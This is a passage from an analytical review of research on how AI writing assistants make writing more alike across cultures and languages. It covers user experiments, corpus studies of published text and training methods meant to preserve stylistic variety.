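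None of the experiments below tested tuning for acceptance. They show what happens when suggestions lean toward one culture, whatever caused the lean.

### What Indian and American writers accepted

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. They randomly assigned 65 participants to see completions from GPT-4o, up to ten words at a time, while the others wrote without suggestions. Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English for each of four tasks: describing a favorite food, a public figure, and a festival or holiday, and writing an email to ask their boss for two weeks' leave.

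The researchers told the model the topic but not the writer's country. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Sushi is not a Western dish, so the suggestions seem to lean toward what Americans often write about.

| Average per task | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text from the assistant | 53% | 42% |
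| Tasks where the writer changed or deleted an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Time without the assistant | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time with the assistant | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

Indians accepted suggestions at a rate about a third higher than Americans did, but the time saved did not differ significantly between the two groups. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians wrote fewer words per second for each suggestion they accepted. A maker who looked only at acceptance would conclude that the assistant suited Indians better.

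That measure is hard to interpret because writing speed includes the words people type themselves. Someone who accepts more suggestions can therefore get a lower score even if each one saves just as much time. If two people both write 30 words a minute, and one accepts three suggestions and the other six, their scores are 10 and 5. A rough alternative is to divide the time saved by the share of the text that came from the assistant. This gives about 1.9 seconds per percentage point for Indians and 1.7 for Americans, which is practically the same.

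Agarwal and colleagues also argue that the suggestions suited Indians less well, citing how often Indians had to modify them. The gap is about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance. They call it highly significant, but their test treated 100 resamples of the same data as independent observations. The experiment does support the claim that Indians accepted more suggestions without saving detectably more time. Acceptance was therefore a poor guide to which group the assistant helped more, even before considering how the writing changed.

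### Which group moved

Essays by Indians and Americans on the same topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 without the assistant and 0.54 with it. Essays from the same country also became more alike, but the standardized effect sizes were smaller, at 0.26 among Indians and 0.33 among Americans, compared with 0.44 between the two countries. This suggests that the gap between the countries narrowed.

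To find out which group's writing had shifted toward the other's, the researchers compared each country's assisted essays with the other's unassisted essays. The assistant brought Indians' essays closer to Americans' unassisted writing (*d* = 0.22) and, to a lesser extent, Americans' essays closer to Indians' (*d* = 0.12). Indians had taken more of their text from the assistant, which could explain some of the difference.

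A program trained to identify which country an essay came from was right 91 percent of the time for unassisted essays and 84 percent for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent. Always answering "India" would have scored about 55 percent. An email about leave needn't mention a national dish or a film star, so the program had probably been relying on subtler writing habits. The 60 percent figure is imprecise, though, because there were only 65 assisted emails.

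Vocabulary changed most clearly. Without the assistant, Indians' essays had a lower type-token ratio than Americans'. With it, the Indians' ratio rose until there was no detectable difference, while the Americans' stayed the same. The Indians' vocabulary became more varied as it moved toward the American norm, so convergence on a majority norm doesn't have to make language poorer. Grammar correction doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the convergence, since errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

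The essays written with the assistant may have had poorer detail. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without it described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows, while another who had it wrote about family gatherings, "joyous celebrations" and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An unassisted essay on biryani explained the Malabar style, with nutmeg in the dish and raita, lemon pickle and date chutney on the side, while an assisted one praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

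The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and did not count how often such details disappeared. At least one of their other pairs fits the pattern less well, because the assisted essay on Ugadi, a new year festival, describes prayers and an offering to the deities that the unassisted essay doesn't mention.

There is also little sign that people changed their favorites. Of the 24 Indians who wrote alone, 13 chose an Indian public figure, three wrote about Christmas, and none chose sushi. Of the 36 who had the assistant, 16 chose an Indian public figure, five wrote about Christmas, and three chose sushi. All of these differences could be due to chance. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity the assistant suggested, so people did resist suggestions that were plainly wrong for them, but a phrase like "rich flavors and spices" is harder to resist because it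 isn't wrong.

### Drafts that lean the other way

If people adopt majority norms because an assistant suggests them, an assistant that suggests different norms should shift their writing toward those instead. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* with 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone, and for the other two they could start from a direct draft or from an indirect, apologetic one. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and "would it be possible to", per 100 words.

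Without a draft, Japanese participants used significantly more of these markers than Americans did. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.70 and the Americans' by 0.53. The indirect draft raised the Americans' count by 4.90 and the Japanese participants' by 0.23. So Americans can lose their usual style as easily as Japanese participants if the draft comes from another culture.

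Sakai and colleagues conclude that a mismatched draft has more influence, but most of this is explained by how much of the draft people kept. On average, between 87 and 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. When people keep nearly everything, their writing shifts by about the distance between the draft and their usual style, and that distance is larger for a draft from another culture. The researchers also picked the most contrasting drafts they could generate, so an ordinary draft would probably shift people less. They analyzed only participants who asked for both drafts, which excluded 50 of 139 Americans but only 3 of 89 Japanese participants.

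While preparing the drafts, the researchers noticed that those written in response to Japanese prompts averaged 10.48 markers per 100 words once translated into English, compared with 7.75 for English prompts. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese may therefore get something closer to local custom than this experiment's direct drafts. Some of the pull toward American norms probably comes from writing in English.

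In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), nearly half of the multilingual writers surveyed used AI only in English, and 60 percent of those had never tried another language. Those who had tried other languages rated French, German, Hebrew and Russian, among others, at 8 or higher on average, on a scale where English was 10, and gave lower scores to languages with less text online. If multilingual writers keep using AI only in English, its makers will also collect fewer acceptances and ratings in other languages, and the average of that feedback will lean further toward English.

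### Other Englishes

Changing the prompt seems to work less well for varieties of English. Christian Mair, another of the sociolinguists in Ugwuanyi and colleagues' discussion, argues that standard American English alone dominates models' formal writing. When he asked for British English, the models could not maintain even British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. The discussion also cites *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) for evidence that ChatGPT's answers revert to American English.

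Asking for a less dominant variety of English can produce a caricature. Kuteeva had ChatGPT rewrite a research article's abstract in Nigerian English. The result was close to Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language, and no journal would have recognized it as academic prose. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher, got Pidgin from another assistant. With such assistants, a Nigerian academic who wants formal Nigerian English would have to choose between American English and a stereotype.

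Experts ran these trials with a few prompts, and newer models may do better. Human readers can also enforce these norms. Iker Erdocia, who works in Dublin, writes "avail of something", which is normal in Ireland, but both AI assistants and human reviewers correct it to "avail themselves of".

### Native-language traces in research abstracts

People often carry habits from their first language into English. Japanese has no articles, for example, so a Japanese researcher may use "the" less often than a German one. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, examined whether such traces are fading. They trained language models to predict which of eight groups had written an abstract: American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. They then tested the models on abstracts of computational linguistics papers from three periods, with 50 abstracts per group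 in each period.

The better of Utami and Sasano's two classifiers was right 73 percent of the time for papers up to 2015, 65 percent for 2016 to 2022 and 63 percent for 2023 to 2025, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Only the first drop was statistically significant. Most of the measured decline therefore came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. It coincided with a big improvement in machine translation in 2016, but Utami and Sasano don't know which tools the papers' writers used, and research topics changed over the same years. The samples are also too small to rule out a further fall of several points since 2023.

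Japanese and British abstracts became much harder to identify, while Chinese ones remained about as easy to identify as before. The researchers speculate that Chinese authors use Chinese models, which may standardize English differently. French, German and Italian authors used fewer articles in the last period, approaching the level previously typical of East Asian authors, so not every group simply moved toward native English.

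Utami and Sasano also had GPT-4o polish the abstracts from before 2016, with requests ranging from light proofreading to a full rewrite for fluency. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73 to 48 percent, a larger drop than a decade of change had produced. The share of British abstracts it recognized fell from 56 to 11 percent.

Based on the published precision and recall, the number of abstracts the classifier labeled American rose from about 58 to 114 out of 400. This fits Sourati and colleagues' finding that rewriting can amplify traits of dominant groups. But the number labeled Korean also rose, from about 47 to 86, probably not because GPT-4o writes like a Korean researcher. The classifier must pick one of eight labels, so when a text loses the traces of its author's background, its label may be weak evidence of where the style came from. The authors' backgrounds are also estimates, based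 on names and institutions.

### A model of linguistic monoculture

Thejaswi and colleagues use the term "linguistic monoculture" for a loss of variety in how a whole population writes. In their mathematical model, each author has a preferred style, *r*, and ends up with a mixture of that style and the assistant's, *q*:

$$\text{final style} = (1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda q.$$

The number λ measures how much an author conforms. If everyone conforms equally, the difference between any two authors shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size. If the maker also keeps retraining the assistant on what people write, the assistant's style settles at a weighted average of the authors' preferred styles.

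Suppose the 80 majority users prefer to phrase 20 percent of their requests indirectly, and the 20 minority users prefer to phrase 80 percent that way. If retraining weights every user equally, the assistant settles at 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 percent. With λ = 0.5, each group moves halfway to that rate, the majority to 26 percent and the minority to 56 percent. The minority therefore moves 24 points, compared with 6 for the majority.

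The result is worse for the minority if it conforms more, as Indians' higher acceptance suggests it might. With λ = 0.4 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority, the assistant settles at about 29 percent and the minority at about 49 percent. Because minority writers adopt more of the assistant's style, they put less of their own into the text it learns from, and their weight in the average falls from 20 to 14 percent.

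Thejaswi and colleagues then let authors choose how much to conform. Conforming brings a benefit *b*, because readers find familiar prose clear and polished, but has a cost *c*, because the author gives up a preferred style. Authors also place a value θ on differing from one another. If all authors have the same *b*, *c* and θ, and *b* is more than twice θ, then the level each would choose and the level that would be best for the group are

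$$\lambda_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\text{best}} = \frac{b-2\theta}{b-2\theta+c}.$$

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose a conformity level of λ = 2/3, although 1/2 would leave them better off on average. Each writer ignores that conforming also makes everyone else less distinctive. If nobody cares about being distinctive (θ = 0), the chosen and best levels are equal and conforming does no harm. This is theory, and nobody has measured these quantities for real writers. It means that writing can become too similar even when every writer freely chooses to conform.

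### Writers who want standard English

Many people use an assistant because they want to write like the majority. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) cites research in which people writing in a second language accepted more suggestions than native speakers and found them more helpful. Second-language writers may also pause more often, which gives completions more chances to appear.

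Researchers seem to want this help too. *Patterns and Purposes* (2025) sampled declarations of AI use in journal articles and found that 112 of 135 came from non-native speakers, although native speakers may be less likely to declare it. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers rose from 3.8 to 19.3 percent in non-English-speaking countries between 2021 and 2024, and from 5.7 to 17.1 percent in English-speaking ones. It also found that growth was greater where people knew less English.

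For a scientist who has no English-speaking colleague and can't afford an editor, a writing assistant can determine whether reviewers discuss the research or the grammar. Kuteeva, who edits a journal, now sends fewer manuscripts back for language checking. Erdocia adds that journals were demanding a vaguely defined "good English" long before AI. Without writing assistants, journals would still demand it, and meeting that demand would be more expensive.

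Someone who wants correct English doesn't necessarily want the other changes that come with it. An Indian writer may be glad to have a grammatical article corrected without wanting to lose the Malabar recipe. Some participants in *Reactive Writers* didn't feel they were making a choice, because the suggested text was already on the screen.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave 149 Indians and Americans tasks adapted from Agarwal's experiment. Indians again relied more on the assistant than Americans did. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. On average, they took about 20 percent less of their text from the assistant than participants who didn't see the values.

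This suggests people weren't firmly committed to the wording they would otherwise have accepted, but it doesn't show that they had been accepting values they disagreed with. Gao and colleagues found most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so the chart may simply have made people warier of AI.

A better test would vary which style is the default. Researchers could randomly show Indian writers an American-style suggestion, an Indian-style one, or both side by side in random order. The two versions would need to be equally fluent and correct, or people might choose the American one just for its grammar. Suppose 60 percent used the American style when it was the only one offered. If only 25 percent picked it when they saw both, most of its use would have come from the default. If 60 percent still picked it when they saw both, they probably wanted it.

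Researchers could also have the same writers address different readers. Someone who deliberately uses American English for an editor in New York has no reason to use it in a message to a cousin in Kochi. If the assistant made both messages equally American, it would be hard to argue that the writer had chosen the style to suit the reader.

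## What published writing shows

If writing assistants make texts more alike outside the laboratory, published writing should have become more similar since people began using them. Researchers have looked for this change in short stories, news, research papers and web pages. Nobody assigned assistants to these writers at random, so other changes over the same years could explain any increase in similarity. The collections also don't record which assistant a writer used or what its maker had optimized it for. They can therefore help show whether different people's texts have grown more alike, but not whether optimizing for accepted suggestions caused it.

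Most of the researchers compare writing from before and after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This date is better for studying chatbots than completion tools, since Google had already added Smart Compose to Gmail by 2019. If accepting its suggestions had been making emails more alike for years, researchers using this comparison would count that change as part of the normal trend.

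### How researchers detect a change

One method is to follow a measure over time and see whether its trend changes. Suppose a measure of variety stands at 62 in 2020, 60 in 2022 and 54 in 2024. The measure was already falling by a point a year before 2022, so the earlier trend accounts for two of the six points lost after that. Only the other four need a new explanation, such as ChatGPT. A change in the trend shows roughly when something happened, but it doesn't identify the cause.

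Another method estimates how much of the text came from AI. Detection programs make mistakes in both directions, but researchers can correct for this if they know how often. If a detector catches a share *s* of AI texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, then

$$\text{true share of AI texts} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}.$$

For example, suppose a detector correctly flags 80 percent of AI texts and wrongly flags 3 percent of human ones. If it flags 18.4 percent of a collection, the true share of AI texts is (0.184 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or 20 percent.

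*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied a more elaborate correction to 5.1 million web pages. It estimated false alarms partly from pages collected before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, and let the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. It concluded that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text generated or edited by AI. The share was 11.6 percent on the most widely linked sites and 27.5 percent on the least linked, which include many small businesses and personal pages. A page written entirely by AI counts the same as one where a person accepted some edits, so these figures don't show how many people write with an assistant, or whether their texts are more alike.

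Researchers also count words that language models use much more often than people do, such as "delve". Rare words are a sensitive signal because a few writers can multiply their frequency. But such an increase is weak evidence that writing has become more alike overall. If the share of articles containing "delve" rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance that two random articles both contain it is still 1 in 10,000.

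### Stories, local news and research abstracts

The largest study to measure sameness itself, by Sourati and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. Three of these track change over time: 318,490 stories from a creative writing forum on Reddit, 379,583 articles from the American local news network Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. For each month, the researchers averaged the variances of the five features in their style score, which measures writing complexity.

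| | Stories | Local news | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in variance before ChatGPT | No clear trend | Rising slightly | Falling |
| Sudden change at the release | None detected | Large fall | None detected |
| Change in the trend afterwards | Downward | Downward | Downward |
| Did the share of AI text help predict the variance? | Yes | No | Yes |

Variance trended downward in all three after ChatGPT's release, compared with before. In the abstracts, it had been falling since at least 2018, so ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, but the decline became nearly three times as steep after the release. Only local news had a sudden drop. People took up chatbots gradually, and months with more AI text did not help predict the variance, so a change in Patch's contributors or editing would explain the drop at least as well as chatbot use. The news articles also end in November 2023, only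 a year after the release.

The last row of the table comes from a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve forecasts of another compared with using the second series' past values alone. For the stories, the test used the previous 20 months of both series. Its positive result is fragile because it required fitting 41 coefficients to about 62 months of data. Even a solid result would not rule out a third cause, such as new members joining the forum, that first raised the share of AI text and later reduced the variance.

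Sourati and colleagues identified AI text with Binoculars, a program that looks for text that language models can easily predict. Because it works best on largely machine-written texts, they argue that homogenization may be greater than they found. For the same reason, someone who accepted a few suggested phrases would probably count as unassisted. Three of the five complexity features also depend on a text's length, so the variance could fall simply because texts became more similar in length.

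### Rewriting texts from before ChatGPT

To remove changes in topic and authorship, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT and had three models, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B, rewrite them. In the main comparisons, the models either rephrased each text or improved its grammar and syntax. The paper's summary gives the fall in the variance of complexity as 21 to 50 percent. (One significant fall in its main table is smaller, at 18 percent.)

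Variance fell significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, request and type of text. In one of the other two, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, it rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. The pattern was less regular in other datasets. When GPT-3.5 rephrased texts, variance fell by 45 percent for speeches from the US Congress but stayed the same for students' stream-of-consciousness essays. Rewriting usually narrows the range of styles, but how much depends on the model and the material.

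The rewritten texts kept most of their content. 87 percent had an embedding similarity to the original above 0.95, where 1 means identical. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of stories and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average. These checks could still miss occasional serious changes. An essay that reverses its conclusion could still score high on embedding similarity because it is about the same subject, and a sample of 20 pairs could easily miss a rare error. The models started from finished texts, so they had less opportunity to make ideas converge than in the co-writing experiments, where people could take arguments from the assistant.

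Computer code shows a similar split between form and content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined entries to programming competitions on Kaggle, a data science website. The entries grew more alike in syntax but showed no comparable narrowing in meaning. After ChatGPT's release, entrants also converged on 42 as their random seed, a starting number for which almost any value would work.

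### What the rewrites hid about their authors

Differences in style can carry information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess writers' traits from their original texts, then tested them on the rewritten versions. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most members of a group and rarely puts anyone else in it. The score fell by about 0.06 on average, which matters because the programs were not much better than guessing to begin with. The last column of this table shows how much of their advantage over guessing they lost.

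| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Guessing | Advantage lost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The programs had learned only from original texts, so part of the loss may come from cues that changed form rather than disappeared. When Chen and Chen retrained their program on polished messages, it recovered about half of what it had lost on toxicity and politeness.

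When the programs made new mistakes, they more often took the rewritten texts for the work of people who were older, male, Democratic, more concerned with morality and less empathic. The data on age, gender and party came from speeches in Congress over some 140 years, so "older" here means closer to the speeches of older politicians. It would be a stretch to apply these findings to everyday writing such as emails.

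Sourati and colleagues also checked whether rewriting weakened known links between traits and types of words. Men in Congress used fewer negative emotion words than women, with an effect size of 0.25. After rewriting, the gap shrank to 0.09 and was no longer significant. But some of the links they count as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to make it no longer significant. Other links, such as the one between neuroticism and negative emotion words, remained intact. The programs' lower scores are better evidence that identity cues weakened than the number of links that lost significance is.

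### Forty-four years of conference papers

A study published in September 2026 seemed to contradict this picture. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers, covering all 44 of its proceedings between 1982 and 2026. They compared papers from 2021–2023 with those from 2024–2026, because the 2024 conference, with its deadline in September 2023, was the first whose papers could have been written with ChatGPT. They then ranked the change between these two periods against 37 earlier changes between neighboring three-year periods.

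| Measure | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 | Rank among the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters per word | 5.36 | 5.63 | Largest |
| Reading ease (lower is harder) | 29.4 | 22.3 | Largest |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | 91.4 | 108.6 | Largest |
| First-person references per 10,000 words | 176.6 | 152.8 | Largest |
| Words per sentence | 22.89 | 21.88 | Largest |
| Hedges, such as "may", per 10,000 words | 95.9 | 97.8 | 24th percentile |
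| Variation in sentence length | 0.54 | 0.54 | 3rd percentile |

The papers' vocabulary became more varied, as measured by MTLD, the average length a text runs before its words begin to repeat. Kosch and colleagues conclude that CHI papers mostly did not become more alike, and that language models sped up a change already under way. To find when the trend shifted, they fitted one straight line to the years before a possible break and another to the years after it, then chose the break that gave the best fit. For word choice and vocabulary, that break fell between 2021 and 2023.

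Most of the change came later than these break years suggest. A line fitted to a steepening curve can begin before the steep part. Vocabulary diversity (MTLD) was 93.6 in 2020 and 91.8 in 2023, then rose to 128.9 in 2026. Reading ease fell by 4.0 points between 2020 and 2023, and by 9.7 points over the next three years. CHI papers were already getting harder to read before ChatGPT, but almost all of the increase in vocabulary diversity came afterwards.

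Vocabulary can grow richer within each paper while the papers become more alike. In Sourati and colleagues' data, average complexity similarly rose while its variance fell. The CHI result therefore contradicts the idea that assistants impoverish vocabulary, but not the finding that styles converge.

Greater variety may even be a sign of AI use. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that lexical diversity was two standard deviations higher in its AI-generated documents than in its human ones. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that the vocabulary of Wikipedia articles has also become more varied. But *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025), which studied essays from online courses, found that the average type-token ratio fell from 0.617 before ChatGPT to 0.577 at least a year after its release. The standard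 deviation rose from 0.091 to 0.113, so these essays became less alike on this measure. Longer essays could explain the lower average, since the ratio falls with length.

Only one of the CHI measures directly compares the wording of different papers. Kosch and colleagues repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year and counted the four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of them. The share of such phrases stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 percent for about a decade, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39 percent in 2026. This is weak evidence for homogenization by chatbots, because the rise began three conferences too early for chatbots to have caused it and disappeared when AI use should have been at its highest. Such counts are also easy to get wrong. An earlier version showed a decline in shared phrases, but the researchers then found that many of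 those phrases came from the publisher's copyright notice.

### Overused words in 34 languages

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) is the most wide-ranging study of individual words. Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, cut each in half and had GPT-4.1-mini complete the first half. He then compared the model's endings with the real ones to find which words it overuses in the same context. In English, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the real ones. Verbs with this meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

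Juzek then measured how often the 20 content words that the model most overused in each language appeared in real news. Their frequency rose by 15.1 percent on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while the frequency of words that the model and people used about equally often fell by 4.5 percent. For the top 50 overused words, the increase was 9.9 percent.

Individual languages differed widely from the average. The overused words rose by 89 percent in Romanian and 25.5 percent in English but fell in eight languages, including by 33 percent in Persian. The collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of which outlet published them, and its mix of outlets changes from year to year. Juzek suggests this may explain some of the falls, but it could equally explain some of the rises. Juzek avoids strong causal claims because the findings are correlational. Many of these words were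 already becoming slightly more common before 2022, so AI may be amplifying an existing trend. The results show similar preferences spreading in many languages, but they don't show that news articles as a whole have become more alike.

Lists of overused words also go out of date quickly. In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell back to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" kept rising. By 2024, 11 of the 17 words on a published list had more than doubled in frequency, but only 6 were still at that level in 2026. Kosch and colleagues think that newer models stopped producing the notorious words. Writers may also have learned to delete them, and word counts can't distinguish these explanations.

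### Writers who moved away from AI style

An average can hide people changing in opposite directions. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) followed 2,100 people who had posted on Discord, a chat platform, both before and after ChatGPT's release. (This is not the Doshi who studied short stories with Hauser.) To measure how much a text resembled writing from the chatbot era, they compared how predictable it was to a small model trained only on text from before 2022 and to Llama 3, a newer model. Text scored high if it was hard for the older model to predict but easy for Llama 3.

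A clustering program sorted most of the writers into three groups. "Adopters", 18 percent of the writers, moved toward the newer style, while "resistors", 21 percent, moved away from it or kept their old one. The largest group, the 41 percent whom Doshi and Li call "pragmatists", wrote more about AI but changed their style only moderately. The remaining 20 percent didn't fit any group.

With starting scores set to 100, the average score across all the Discord messages rose to 123 by mid-2023, then fell to about 101. Research papers followed the same course, rising to 115 and then falling to about 101. Doshi and Li interpret the reversal as people avoiding a style that had become embarrassing.

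The groups' names suggest that the writers made decisions, but nobody asked the writers about them. The groups also overlap, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 1 means clean separation. Llama 3 was trained on more recent text than the older model, so a message about a new game could score high without any influence from AI. Doshi and Li balanced the topics across the two periods, which reduces this problem. Even with these doubts, their results are evidence against the idea that everyone's writing is moving steadily toward one machine style.

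### Other explanations

The change in vocabulary may come from new topics, since CHI now publishes many more papers about AI. Kosch and colleagues tested this explanation by training a program to date papers using only words like "of", "while" and "into", which have little to do with subject matter. Given one paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, it picked the later one 86 percent of the time. When they split an earlier six-year period at 2014, the figure was only 58 percent. "Delve" had also become about as common in papers that never mentioned language models as in those that did.

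*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared earlier papers with AI paraphrases of them to hold topics constant. It concluded that the topics and style of scientific writing had changed at the same time, and that language models could account for the change in style.

Changes in who is writing are harder to rule out. CHI published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) found large changes in papers by Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors and little consistent change in those by German and French authors. If Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors write a growing share of papers, the average will shift even if no individual writes differently. The mix of nationalities can't explain everything, because Utami and Sasano found that abstracts had become denser in all eight language groups they studied. Kosch and colleagues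 did not follow individual authors, but they point out that no earlier turnover at CHI had produced such large shifts.

Editors' and publishers' rules can create or hide a trend in published writing. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, just as its writing began to change. The use of longer words increased by a similar amount in short and long papers, so paper length doesn't explain that increase, but authors who no longer had to save space may have written differently in other ways. The University of Southern California's *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (2026) reports Sourati's suggestion that AI affected news writing less because newsrooms already enforce a consistent style.

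People may also write like a chatbot without using one. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study by Sourati and colleagues, told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that people get used to this predictable style and adopt it to sound influential. Axios also describes research at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that words like "delve" and "meticulous" became more common in 740,249 hours of recorded content. People can't accept suggested text while speaking, although some may have been reading from a script that AI helped to write.

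Imitation would still be an effect of AI, but it wouldn't require anyone to accept a suggestion, so it wouldn't show up in a log of accepted suggestions. It would also make assistants look less influential in comparisons between people who use them and people who don't, because both groups' writing would be changing in the same direction.

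## Designs and targets that could preserve variety

Developers who want to keep people's writing varied could change what an assistant is optimized for, which suggestions it shows, or how people work with it. Researchers have tried all three, mostly in small experiments. None of the experiments below compared an assistant tuned to get its suggestions accepted with one that was not, so they suggest what might keep assisted writing varied, but not how much such tuning reduces variety.

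### Learning from what writers change afterwards

A writer's edits show both which accepted words survived and what replaced the others, while retained characters show only the first. Suppose an assistant drafts "I hope this message finds you well. Could you send the file?" and the writer changes it to "Hi Ana, could you send the file?" *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from this change. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited version, to prefer it to the original draft, or to reduce the amount of editing writers do.

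In the last case, the cost takes the place of the reward in the formula for ideal preference training, with a minus sign:

$$p_1(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{-c(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $c(y)$ is the average amount of editing that draft *y* needs. As before, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the model's probabilities before and after training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model.

If the developer pools everyone's edits, this target still favors the majority. Suppose 60 out of 100 writers like to sign off with "Thanks" and 40 with "Cheers", and they all replace the one they don't like. If each changed word carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.4 for "Thanks" and 0.6 for "Cheers". With β = 0.1, a model that was equally likely to write either will write "Thanks" 88 percent of the time after training. If the developer instead trained a separate model on each person's edits, nearly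 everyone would get the sign-off they like.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods with simulated users. One language model drafted emails and summaries, and another edited them to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as "structured" or "respectful". Before training, email drafts needed about 0.51 edits per word. Imitating the edited versions lowered this to 0.42, and treating them as preferred lowered it to 0.34. For summaries, which started at 0.95, imitation lowered the figure to 0.54, the preference method raised it to 1.08, and combining the two lowered it to 0.21.

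Imitation hardly helped with summaries when the training edits came from a simulated user who fixed only some of the faults in each draft. The figure was 0.94 before training and 0.93 after. Misra and colleagues did not measure whether the texts for different users became more alike.

Real writers also leave much of a model's draft unchanged. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked people to write texts where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants wrote some of the texts alone. For the other texts, a model drafted about 150 words from details they supplied, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves. The researchers analyzed texts by 81 people, using embeddings that place texts by the same author close together.

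Editing moved the drafts toward each person's own style, with an effect size of 0.55. But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to the person's unassisted writing. They were also more alike than texts people had written alone, with an effect size of 1.42. A person's edited texts even resembled other people's edited texts more than their own unassisted writing. (Each person wrote the edited and unassisted texts for different occasions, which may explain some of that gap.)

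Participants felt that the edited drafts represented their style as well as texts they had written alone did, even though some machine style remained. A system that learned from these edits would treat that machine style as something the writers wanted. Developers could reduce this problem by also collecting some unassisted writing from the same people.

### Rewarding variety during training

A developer can also include variety in the reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) sets out a method in which a model writes a group of answers to the same request. The reward for answer *i* is

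$$r_i = \text{quality}_i \times \text{diversity}_i,$$

and the developer can multiply this by a further score for how far the answer departs from a reference set. Multiplying means that a worthless answer earns nothing, however unusual it is.

This reward can still favor a worse answer. Suppose a model writes three openings for a cover letter, and each opening's diversity score is its average distance from the other two. Two of the openings are nearly identical, 0.1 apart, and each is 0.7 from the third. The similar openings each score 0.4 for diversity, and the third scores 0.7. If the similar openings each have a quality of 0.9, each earns a reward of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The third earns more if its quality is above about 0.51. Squaring the quality score before multiplying would raise this minimum to about 0.68, but it would also weaken the incentive for variety.

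Other methods reward randomness in the model's choices, and *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they too give up some average reward for more varied output. If one opening earns 0.9 and another 0.7, a model that uses them equally often averages 0.8 instead of 0.9. The paper also argues that a request often leaves the user's preferences unclear, so developers should consider a range of possible rewards instead of one. For instance, the second opening might average 0.7 because half of users would give it 1 and the other half 0.4, in which case showing it to the first half would lose no reward.

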